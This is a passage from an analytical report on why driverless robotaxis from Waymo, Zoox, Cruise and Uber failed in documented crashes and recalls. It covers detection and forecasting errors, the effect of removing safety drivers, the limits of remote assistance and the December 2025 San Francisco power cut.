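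Zoox says the risk does not occur at higher speeds. According to the company, the car is very unlikely to lose track of a person while it is moving, and a separate system detects impacts and notifies the remote assistance team. The San Francisco impact happened while the car was stationary. Zoox does not say whether the system detected that impact, or how close the car came to the rider after it moved off.

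The company suspended all driverless operations, tested a software update in simulation and on vehicles, and installed it by May 21. The recall covered 270 vehicles, including test cars with drivers.

### Heavy smoke at a fire scene

Smoke is harder to represent in an object list than a person or a pole because it has no fixed edges and hides whatever is behind it. An empty list may mean that the road is clear or that the sensors can't detect what is on it, and the car should respond differently in each case. In the simulated fog tests described earlier, even a lidar detector lost about a quarter of its score.

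On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into an active fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and had not been closed off with cones. It braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it as it reversed out, and firefighters or other responders put cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) records no injuries.

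Zoox describes the defect as a possible failure to detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes, and leaves the cause blank. The hard braking shows that the ADS eventually reacted to something, but it doesn't show whether that was the smoke, a fire engine or a person. A car that enters a fire scene can also obstruct the emergency crew without hitting anyone, a risk Zoox acknowledges in the filing.

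At first Zoox strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from fires. On July 15 it released software that improved the existing ability of all 105 affected robotaxis to detect smoke. The filing includes no figures for the size of the improvement. Zoox reviewed its records and reported no other similar events.

### A police officer hidden by passing traffic

A driver who stops on a police officer's signal must stay stopped until the officer gives a new one, even if a lorry blocks the view. An ADS can follow that rule only if it stores the instruction as well as the officer's position.

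On May 8, 2026, a Waymo car stopped as instructed at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. According to Waymo's filing for recall 26E087, as retold in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), crossing traffic briefly blocked the car's view of the officer, and the intersection appeared clear. The car then moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report, gives a similar account from the company, in which the car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view.

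AutoSpies concludes that the car "apparently forgot" the instruction, but that is the website's interpretation. The tracker may have dropped the officer, or it may have kept the officer's position while the stop instruction expired in another part of the software. These faults would need different repairs, and it is unclear from the press accounts which occurred. The other vehicle was also hidden, so the car could have avoided the collision even without the officer if it had estimated more cautiously what might be behind the obstruction.

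Waymo had probably reported the crash to NHTSA in May, under a standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a Waymo report of a collision in Austin, Texas, that month. The day is redacted, but the other details match. The Waymo car stopped at an intersection where officers were directing traffic, waited for cross traffic to clear and drove in. An officer had directed a car on the crossing road to proceed, and the two collided. The Waymo car was travelling at 8 mph. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars needed towing.

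If this is the same crash, Waymo's first report left out the most important fact, that an officer hidden by traffic had signalled the Waymo car to stop. A reader could easily take the crash for a misunderstanding between two drivers at a busy junction.

Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September and finished on November 6. It filed the recall on November 19, together with another over closed freeway lanes. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

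### A flooded road that the car detected

On April 20, 2026, a Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Better detection would therefore not necessarily have helped. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) places the flooding in San Antonio, Texas, and reports no harm to riders, since the car was empty.

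This was a failure of response, because the ADS had the relevant information but the planner slowed the car when it should have stopped it. Slowing down is sensible for many uncertain hazards, such as a pedestrian who might cross, because it gives the ADS time to collect more data. It is much less useful if the car then enters deep water, where it can lose control.

The distinction is not entirely clear-cut, however. Waymo says the water was "potentially" impassable, so the ADS may have judged it shallow enough to be worth the risk. In that case, the error would resemble the utility pole error, where the car detected the object but underestimated the harm. The filing gives neither the depth of the water nor the car's estimate of it, and leaves the cause field blank.

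On the day of the incident, Waymo began keeping all 3,791 affected vehicles away from places and weather conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. These limits did not change how a car responds when it reaches floodwater. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May. NHTSA replied that the filing lacked the required description of the remedy and told the company to submit an amended version.

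### What the cases share and what they cannot prove

In most of these cases the ADS had registered the person or object before it made the dangerous mistake. Uber's car detected the woman in Tempe more than five seconds before impact, Waymo's software gave the utility pole a damage score, and the Waymo car in May 2026 obeyed the officer before traffic blocked its view. Zoox's car seems to have detected the fallen rider too, since the company described a car that does not "continue" to detect a person beside it. The smoke may be the only hazard that went undetected from the start.

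A higher detection rate on single frames would therefore have helped little in most of these cases. The errors were in what the software retained from one moment to the next, or in what it inferred about an object it had already detected. Average precision does not measure whether the software retains information such as an officer's instruction.

Complete misses could still be common on the road, because the files are a selection of errors with visible consequences. Suppose a robotaxi fails to detect a pedestrian, who sees it coming and steps back onto the kerb. The car does not brake, nobody is hurt, and the company may never learn of the error. A collision or an entry into a fire scene is much more likely to be investigated. The files therefore cannot be used to work out how many errors had no visible consequences.

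Crash and recall files often don't separate detection failures from planning failures. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes a series of collisions with gates and chains either to how the automated driving system detected the barriers or to how it responded to them, without saying which applied to which crash. NHTSA had cited seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told it about nine more. None caused an injury. NBC Washington reported that the software sometimes failed to detect thin or semi-stationary objects. That is plausible for a chain, but it is more definite than anything in the filing. Waymo used similar wording about freeway construction zones in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), where it blamed the wrong priorities, a failure to recognise the zone, or both.

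The number of recalled vehicles does not show how often a fault occurs. Waymo and Zoox report that 100% of the affected vehicles have the defect, because every car with the same software has the same fault, even if it has caused trouble only once. The filings do not give the distance driven or the number of times a car drove through similar conditions without failing. Without those figures, nobody can calculate a failure rate or use the number of recalls to rank the companies. A company with many recalls may have worse software, more cars on the road or a lower threshold for reporting a defect.

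There is also little evidence that the repairs worked. Waymo says its software for gates and chains "significantly reduced" the likelihood of a collision, but gives no number. It released the update in stages from November 7 to December 26, 2024. One of the nine additional collisions happened on December 11, and the filing does not show whether that car already had the new software.

A short description of a defect can be true and still omit the underlying fault. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's movement history whenever its classification of her changed, a fault that could also affect cyclists and vehicles. Uber could have truthfully described the defect as a failure to forecast the path of a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, without mentioning the discarded history. The NTSB could identify the fault because it had the recorded data, which the public does not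 have for any of the Waymo or Zoox recalls.

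## Crash and recall files: movements wrongly forecast

Five safety recalls between 2022 and 2025 involve wrong forecasts of another vehicle's movement. Two came from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, two from Waymo and one from Zoox. As with the earlier recalls, the evidence for what each car forecast is mostly the company's own account.

### A speeding car in the right-turn lane

On the night of June 3, 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic in San Francisco. One oncoming car, a Toyota Prius, was traveling at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. Cruise says in its filing for recall 22E072 (NHTSA, *Equipment Recall Report*, 2022) that its automated driving system forecast that the Prius would turn right. That turn would have taken the Prius into the same side street as the Cruise car and directly into its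 path.

The Cruise car's reflexive planner, a safety feature, braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. Fox Business' *NHTSA investigating Cruise autonomous taxi crash in San Francisco* quotes Cruise's report to the state, which says the car stopped before completing its turn. The Prius then left the right-turn lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's rear right side. Three passengers were in the Cruise car and two people were in the Prius, according to The Drive's *Self Driving Cruise Taxi Crashes With Passengers on Board*. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that people from both cars received treatment for injuries Cruise described as minor.

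The Cruise car stopped in the path that the Prius actually took. It might have got clear if it had kept going, because the Prius hit only its rear corner. A car turning at 10 mph covers 4 metres, roughly its own length, in 0.9 seconds. Starting from a standstill and accelerating at 2 m/s², it needs two seconds to cover the same distance, long enough for the Prius to travel 36 metres at 40 mph.

Cruise considers the forecast reasonable because the Prius was in a right-turn lane. But the Prius's speed was evidence against a turn. Under the cornering limit that Bahari and colleagues used, a car can take a bend with a 10-metre radius at up to about 19 mph. Slowing to that speed from 40 mph takes about 18 metres of hard braking, so a Prius still travelling at 40 mph less than 18 metres from such a bend could not have made the turn. The filing does not include the Prius's distance from the corner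 when the Cruise car braked.

Cruise also says that the ADS had to choose between two risks and took the one less likely to cause a serious collision. That could be true even if the forecast was well calibrated. Suppose stopping led to a side collision if the Prius went straight, continuing led to a frontal collision if it turned right, and the frontal collision had twice the penalty. Stopping would then have the lower expected penalty whenever the chance of a right turn was above one in three.

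According to the police report, the other driver was mostly at fault. Cruise stopped its cars from making such turns and reduced its service area until July 6, when it had updated the software on all 80 vehicles. The company says the new version would have chosen a path that avoided the collision.

Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this kind. Recall filings rarely include such a count. Most of those turns presumably involved no speeding car in the wrong lane, so the chance of a collision when one did appear could have been far higher than one in 123,560.

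### A bus with its front half hidden

On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise describes the sequence in its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). The car detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop ahead of it. As the bus moved into the car's lane, the rear section hid the front one, and the bus began to slow down. The automated driving system treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

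Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* gives the impact speed as about 10 mph and reports minor damage and no injuries. Cruise does not publish the car's initial speed or braking rate, but the delay in braking may have been very short. If the bus had already stopped and the car was braking at 7 m/s², the car needed only another 1.4 metres to stop. At an initial speed of 20 mph, braking 0.16 seconds earlier would have provided that distance.

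An ADS needs to keep track of objects its sensors can no longer detect, as the case of the hidden police officer showed. Cruise's software did keep track of the front of the bus, but it gave an outdated forecast more weight than a current measurement. A joint connects the front of the bus to the rear, so the front cannot keep going for long when the rear slows down. The speed of the visible rear was therefore good evidence of how the hidden front was moving, but the software instead used its assumption about the front to forecast the rear.

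According to Cruise, the error occurred only if the bus slowed within a few seconds of its front section becoming hidden. This suggests that the ADS corrected or dropped its assumption after those few seconds. Cruise updated its fleet within two days and said simulations showed that such collisions were extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions.

### A pickup towed backwards at an angle

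On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards along the shared center turn lane. According to Waymo's recall filing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, 2024), the pickup's front axle, now at the rear, had a significant steering angle. The pickup therefore travelled at a constant angle to the tow truck, with part of its body in the traffic lane to the right.

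A Waymo car approaching a towed pickup from behind wrongly forecast the pickup's movement, and the car's front left side hit it. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speeds and injured nobody. Neither Waymo car was carrying passengers.

In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo blames a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the vehicle towing it, but does not say where its software predicted the pickup would go. The software may have treated the pickup as an ordinary trailer, which swings back into line when the vehicle pulling it drives straight. Or it may have predicted that the pickup would travel along the line of its own body. At 25 mph, a 15-degree error in the direction of travel puts the predicted position almost 3 metres to one side after a second,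 most of a lane's width. Either mistake could have led the software to predict that a blocked lane was about to clear.

Lack of braking distance probably doesn't explain these collisions. Waymo doesn't report the closing speeds or when each car began to brake, but a car closing on the pickup at 5 mph would have needed only about 1.5 metres to respond and match the pickup's speed. A slow approach would also have given the ADS many chances to compare its forecasts with the pickup's actual movement, yet the mismatch seems to have persisted until contact.

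A chance measurement error is an unlikely explanation for the first collision, because a different car with the same software then made the same kind of mistake and hit the same pickup. Waymo told the police about both collisions that day, but neither of its accounts mentions any warning to its other cars in the minutes between the collisions. It began updating the software on December 20 and had updated all 444 vehicles by January 12, 2024.

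### A car that crept out and stopped

On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. Zoox's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), describes a car that edges out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. At speeds above 40 mph, the automated driving system could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the lane and plan the robotaxi's path accordingly.

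*Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (James, 2025) reprints a company statement that describes the manoeuvre. The robotaxi slowed and steered right because it predicted that the car would continue, but the car stopped in the shoulder lane to let it pass. The robotaxi braked hard but could not avoid the car. The mention of a shoulder lane suggests that the driveway was on the right. If so, steering right would have taken the robotaxi behind the car if the car had pulled out, but towards the car when it stopped.

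The two accounts differ on the other car's speed. Zoox said in its statement that the car approached "quickly", while the filing describes a vehicle that creeps forward. Both descriptions could be accurate at different moments, but a confident forecast that the car would pull out is easier to justify if it was moving quickly.

Overconfidence in a forecast can change the planner's choice. Suppose, as before, that braking in the lane has a penalty of 20 whatever the other car does, while steering behind the car has no penalty if it pulls out and a penalty of 1,000 if it stops. If the forecaster gives a 99% probability to the car pulling out, steering has an expected penalty of 10, so the planner steers. At 90%, the expected penalty is 100, so the planner brakes. The planner chooses differently because the probability of the car stopping rises from 1% to 10%, even though pulling out is still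 by far the likelier outcome.

The filing does not make clear why the problem was limited to speeds above 40 mph. The forecaster may have been less accurate at those speeds, or slower cars may have had time to correct the same error. Under the earlier assumptions, stopping distance increases gradually, from 32 metres at 40 mph to 39 metres at 45 mph, so it does not explain a sharp boundary.

Zoox relied on that boundary when it resumed driverless operations on April 10 in areas with maximum speeds below 40 mph. It did not confirm the root cause until the next day. By April 17 it had updated all 270 affected vehicles, including test cars with drivers.

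### A school bus that seemed to be waiting for the car

Waymo's school-bus recall involved no collision, and the cars only had to stay where they were. When a US school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, drivers generally have to stop and wait until it withdraws those signals.

Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), states that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could drive on too early. The software already had features to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. On August 20, 2025, Waymo released a version that forecast other road users' intentions differently. With this version, the ADS sometimes determined that it was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way.

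Waymo does not publish the forecasts. The new method may have predicted that the bus was about to move off, which would make a car waiting in front of it look like an obstruction. Even if that forecast was correct, it would not have justified driving on, because the car had to wait for the signals to end. Waymo's remedy stopped the ADS from prioritizing clearing the way over remaining stopped. The filing lists no correction to the forecasting method.

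This was a regression, a fault that an update introduces into software that previously worked. The features for priority vehicles existed before the August release, but according to Waymo, cars began to set off early in this way only with that release. The old features and the new forecasts together caused the fault. A test of the forecaster on recorded traffic might have shown an improvement, since the harm came from how another part of the software used the forecasts.

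The new version reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On September 22 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. Waymo's monitoring picked up the event, which the company later identified as the first known case. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on the same date, in which a car stopped, then drove around the front of a bus near students getting off. The two accounts may describe different events, because the car stopped only in NHTSA's.

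NHTSA opened its investigation on October 17. That month, Waymo's engineers found this fault while examining a rise in the rate at which its cars passed school buses with extended stop arms. On October 30, a company committee approved a hotfix, an update released outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and November 17, eight weeks after the first known event.

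Waymo linked the fault to 12 police citations for events between September 25 and November 14, and reported no collisions. The citations do not cover every error, since the first known event did not lead to a citation. Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes after the start of the school year, including five after a letter from Waymo on November 5. Some of the 14 earlier passes may have had other causes or happened before the new software arrived.

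Waymo says the sensors and software for avoiding pedestrians continued to work while its cars passed the buses. This probably reduced the danger, but 12 events are too few to show by how much. Even if one pass in 20 led to a collision, there would be a 54% chance of no collisions in 12 passes. The last citation came nine days after the hotfix rollout began, and the filing does not show whether that car had received it. According to The Straits Times, investigators were still examining whether the hotfix worked a year later.

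The fault behind Cruise's bus collision was also a regression, which the company traced to a software release on January 12, 2023, ten weeks before the crash. The towed-pickup recall, by contrast, covers software going back to March 2022, and Waymo does not name an update that introduced the error. The filings for the left turn and the creeping car list the first affected release but not whether the fault was new in it.

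### Unusual objects or too much certainty

Cruise calls the left-turn crash "singular", and Waymo calls an encounter with a pickup towed that way "exceptionally rare". One explanation for the errors is therefore that forecasting software fails on unusual objects. Another is that the cars acted on one forecast as if it were certain.

| Case | Was the object unusual? | Did the car treat one forecast as certain? |
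|---|---|---|
| Left turn, 2022 | No, it was an ordinary car in an unusual manoeuvre | Unclear, since Cruise says the ADS weighed two risks |
| Articulated bus, 2023 | No, Cruise's cars met such buses every day | Largely, until it braked |
| Towed pickup, 2023 | Yes | Possibly, but Waymo gives no probabilities |
| Creeping car, 2025 | No | Largely, on Zoox's account |
| School bus, 2025 | No | Partly, but a wrong priority also caused the error |

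Only the towed pickup clearly fits the first explanation. Cruise itself called the bus's behaviour "reasonable and predictable", and cars often edge out of driveways. The explanation fits more cases if it also covers unusual movements and combinations of events. Benchmarks partly support this broader version, because forecasters make larger errors in rare manoeuvres. But almost any crash looks unusual once an investigator lists enough details, so the broader version is hard to disprove and gives engineers little idea of what to repair.

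Too much certainty in one forecast explains more of the cases. Zoox's car steered into a space that was safe only if the other vehicle pulled out, and Cruise's car delayed braking because it forecast that the bus would keep moving. A planner that also planned for the other possibility would have had a reason to slow down sooner or stay in its lane in both cases. This explanation also fits simulations by Bouzidi and colleagues, in which planning for several forecasts led to fewer collisions, although the simulations did not test these companies' software.

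The left-turn crash is a weaker example. Once the Cruise car was in the middle of the intersection, stopping and continuing may both have been dangerous, and a planner that considered both forecasts could still have stopped. Better probabilities might have prevented some of the school-bus violations, but a firm rule to wait for the bus's signals would have prevented them even with a poor forecast.

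Testing the explanation properly would require the probabilities each forecaster gave in the seconds before the error and the planner's response. NHTSA asked Waymo for part of this data in the school-bus investigation. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers video of each incident alongside the car's planned paths and the predicted trajectories of other road users. Such data could also show which component to repair. If Zoox's forecaster gave a 99% probability that the car would pull out, its probabilities needed recalibrating, but if it gave 80% and the planner ignored the other 20%, the planner was at fault.

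## Operating records: what changes when no driver can intervene

A safety driver can brake for a pedestrian the software has missed. In a driverless vehicle nobody on board can, so a dangerous error causes harm unless the software corrects it in time or other road users get out of the way. The effect of removing the driver depends on how many dangerous errors the driver was catching.

### The supervision arithmetic

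Suppose an ADS makes E dangerous errors per million miles, and a supervising driver catches a share c of them. The remaining E(1 − c) do harm. Without the driver all E do harm, so removing the driver multiplies harmful errors by:

E / E(1 − c) = 1/(1 − c)

If the driver catches half the errors, removing the driver doubles the harm. If the driver catches 90%, removal multiplies the harm by 10, and at 99%, by 100. Small differences matter a great deal when the catch rate is high, since going from 98% to 99% doubles the multiplier from 50 to 100.

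The formula treats all errors alike, but a driver is much more likely to catch slow ones. Suppose that half of 100 dangerous errors would cause harm within a second, and the driver catches 10% of those. The other half would take ten seconds or more, and the driver catches 98%. With the driver on board, 45 fast errors and one slow error cause harm. Without the driver, all 100 do. The total roughly doubles, but harmful slow errors become 50 times as common. A company that had tested only with safety drivers would have seen very few slow errors cause harm.

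### Disengagement reports and supervision studies

California's testing rules introduced annual reports of disengagements, which are occasions when the ADS fails or safety requires the driver to take over. In 2020 Waymo reported 21 disengagements in about 629,000 miles. The reports include the errors that drivers caught but not those they let pass, so nobody can calculate c from them. Companies also decide for themselves which takeovers were necessary for safety. A low count could result from good software, easy routes or inattentive drivers.

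*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), by Schwall, Daniel and colleagues at Waymo, covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained operator at the wheel. After each takeover, Waymo simulated what would have happened without it. The paper reports 47 collisions and minor contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. Based on these figures, there would have been 2.6 times as many collisions and contacts without the operators.

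The 62% does not measure the share of software errors that operators caught, because nearly all the events involved a mistake by another road user. Operators can do little about some of these, such as a car running into them from behind. The count of 29 prevented contacts also depends on Waymo's own simulation.

Experiments can measure c directly for a staged error. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had volunteers supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for half an hour. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane, exposing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the automation would not avoid. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it, although the researchers had told them about the system's limits or reminded them to watch the road. c was therefore 72%, which gives a multiplier of 3.6. But the volunteers were not professional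 test drivers, and a sudden obstacle does not represent every kind of error.

### The case that removal costs less than it seems

People supervise reliable automation badly because they rarely have anything to do. Before the 2018 crash in Tempe, Uber's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian for several seconds, while the safety driver was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or hit her more slowly.

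A company can also use the presence of a supervisor to justify weaker software. Uber's ADS held back emergency braking for a second partly to let the driver take over, a design that makes no sense in a car without a driver. And a company can wait to remove drivers until it has reduced the software's errors, whereas the formula assumes that E stays the same.

These are good reasons to doubt a hundredfold increase in sudden collisions, but they apply much less to slow errors. Even a driver who glances at the road only every few seconds will notice that the car has been standing at a junction for two minutes. Three well-documented failures of driverless cars were slow errors of this kind.

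### A pedestrian under a Cruise car

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. According to Cruise's filing with NHTSA for recall 23E086, the car steered right and braked hard but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging her along. California's Department of Motor Vehicles put the distance at about 20 feet.

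Cruise's software selected its response to a collision based on features such as the location of the impact, its apparent severity and who else was involved. It incorrectly classified this impact as a side collision. Pulling over after a side collision is often sensible because it clears the lane and lowers the risk of another crash, but it is the wrong response when someone is on the ground in front of the car.

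A driver who had just watched a woman land in front of the car would probably have guessed that she was under the bumper and kept the car stopped, even though a human would have had no better view of her there. The initial stop also gave time to think, so a safety driver who had failed to prevent the impact could still have caught this error.

Cruise estimated that a collision of this type, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo now adds 50 million driverless miles each quarter. At that rate, a fault with the same frequency would cause two to 20 such collisions a year. The wide range suggests that Cruise had little data. The faulty subsystem had been in Cruise's driverless software for two years and was in all 950 recalled units.

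On October 26, Cruise paused its driverless fleet, two days after the DMV suspended its permits. It kept its supervised test cars on the road and installed the repair on them first, evidently relying on safety drivers to catch any software errors.

The NTSB reports that after the Santa Monica collision in January 2026, a Waymo remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, tasks that would otherwise fall to a driver. Calling for help before moving the car is much safer than Cruise's order of events, but it requires the car to stay still until someone has checked on the person it hit.

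### A school bus and a wrong answer

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus because a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. According to the NTSB, the bus was picking up children at 7:55 a.m., in daylight and clear weather, on a dry road.

The Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent its question, a fourth vehicle went by, and the agent in Novi answered "No". The Waymo car drove on and the vehicle behind it followed. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus presumably had human drivers, so an ordinary driver might not have done better, but a trained safety driver who knew about Waymo's trouble with school buses probably would have.

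The ADS had already made the right decision when it stopped. A short calculation shows how a confirmation request can undo such a decision. Suppose the ADS is 90% sure that the signals are active and treats remote agents as right 99% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is:

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 8%

If the ADS uses an agent accuracy of only 95%, the result is 32%. These numbers are illustrative. A planner with the 2% threshold from the pedestrian example would have kept waiting in either case, so a firm rule for school buses could have kept the vehicle stopped despite the agent's mistake. How Waymo's software weighs an agent's answer is not publicly known.

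*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, raises the possibility that a slow connection or an agent without a US driver's licence contributed to the error. Neither seems likely, because Waymo gives the typical delay for its US centres as 150 milliseconds, far too short to matter to a parked car, and the agents with only foreign licences work overseas. The office's stronger objection is that this car followed dangerous advice after all seven companies had assured the office that their cars would ignore it.

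### The limits of remote assistance

Remote assistance helps mainly when a car requests it. When an ADS misses a pedestrian, nothing in its object list reveals the error or triggers a request, so remote assistance does almost nothing about the errors that matter most in the stopping-distance calculations. The same is true when the ADS assigns high confidence to a wrong forecast.

Even if a car requests remote help promptly, the answer may arrive too late. At 25 mph a car covers 33 metres in three seconds, more than twice its stopping distance on a dry road, and a remote worker needs at least that long to look at a video feed and reply. Connection delay adds comparatively little. Markey's office lists average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds and a worst case of 500 milliseconds at the shuttle company May Mobility. These delays would matter far more if the remote worker were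 steering the car.

Most companies do not allow remote driving. Waymo told a senator it had never used it on US roads, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some of Waymo's US staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but at the time they had done so only in training. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph. Remote driving could clear a blocked junction sooner, but it makes the car's safety depend on a mobile connection.

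If no assistant answers, the ADS needs a safe way to wait. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told the senator that its truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. That design is sound when an unusual road closure prompted the request for help, but less reassuring when the cause was smoke or a failed sensor, because the truck needs the same sensors to find the shoulder.

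All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell how much of a robotaxi's record is due to its software, or how many requests for help remote staff would receive at once if a whole city became difficult to drive in.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars first sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and stood still until the agent answered.

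The timeline below combines Waymo's account, from its filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), with the city's, from the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo's cars detect the first dark signals |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
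| About 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car blocking a street near a working fire, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives its largest volume of reports about driverless cars |

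Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 reportable stops. The state defines these as stops of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, later wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure counts stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once. Waymo says that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and that some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that company staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and first responders made two (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026).

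The queue for answers explains how a cautious rule could stop so many cars. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). Suppose 35 of those agents are free to help San Francisco and each request takes a minute, so they can answer 35 requests a minute. If 600 cars each request help once every 20 minutes of driving, about 30 requests arrive per minute and most are answered promptly. If dark signals make each car request help every 10 minutes of driving, the agents can keep only 350 cars moving. The other 250 are waiting, for about seven minutes each. The figures in this example are assumptions, but they show that doubling how often cars request help can lengthen waits enough to cause a traffic jam.

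Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars got into difficulty. Waymo suspended it almost an hour after the surge in requests, which supports his view. But the cars were designed to wait for confirmation. Waymo says it set up the confirmation process during early deployment and had to adapt it to its current scale.

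If each car had had a driver, the drivers could have waved each other through, made way for an ambulance or parked in a side street without waiting for an agent who was busy with another car. They would still have had trouble at dark junctions, and the outage would have caused congestion even without robotaxis.

Firefighters dealing with a stopped robotaxi first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external speaker, and may then have to move the car themselves. The company's hotline was little help one evening, when dispatchers made 31 calls to it totaling two hours and 36 minutes. One employee spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. A California law passed in 2024 requires operators to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds, starting in July 2026.

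The full effect on the city is unknown. SFMTA found 42 separate reports involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It believes the true number of incidents was much higher, because staff put emergency work ahead of record-keeping. Waymo has the duration and location of every long stop but treats them as confidential. SFCTA reports that at a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

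Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and can mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. This should shorten queues, but the cars will also cross more dark junctions without a human check. Waymo has not published how often the agents' answers were preventing mistakes, which is needed to judge whether the change is worthwhile.

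### One error across a fleet

Driverless cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake in the same situation. Two Waymo cars, for example, hit the same towed pickup within minutes of each other. Human drivers' mistakes vary more because drivers have different habits and views of the road, so one may misread a dark traffic signal that the next handles correctly.

Suppose a city has 1,000 kinds of unusual scene, all equally common. Human drivers misread one encounter in 1,000, at random. The software handles 999 kinds perfectly and always fails on the other one. Both have an error rate of 0.1% on ordinary days, so comparing those rates would not reveal the software's weakness. But if a storm or power cut produces 500 encounters with the kind it can't handle in one afternoon, the software fails 500 times, while human drivers probably fail once or not at all.

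Real software is less uniform than this, because small differences in distance, light or traffic can change its output. Most of Waymo's cars did cross the dark signals. The failures were also linked because all the cars relied on the same group of remote agents. The cars also blocked each other, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

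The school-bus violations spread over months instead of hours. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (The Star, 2026) reports violations on January 12 and 14, after the December 2025 recall, and *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (Talk1370, 2026) reports another on March 25. Because the January 12 case involved a wrong answer from a human, these later violations show that a fleet can keep breaking the same rule for different reasons, but they do not prove that the original fault survived the update.

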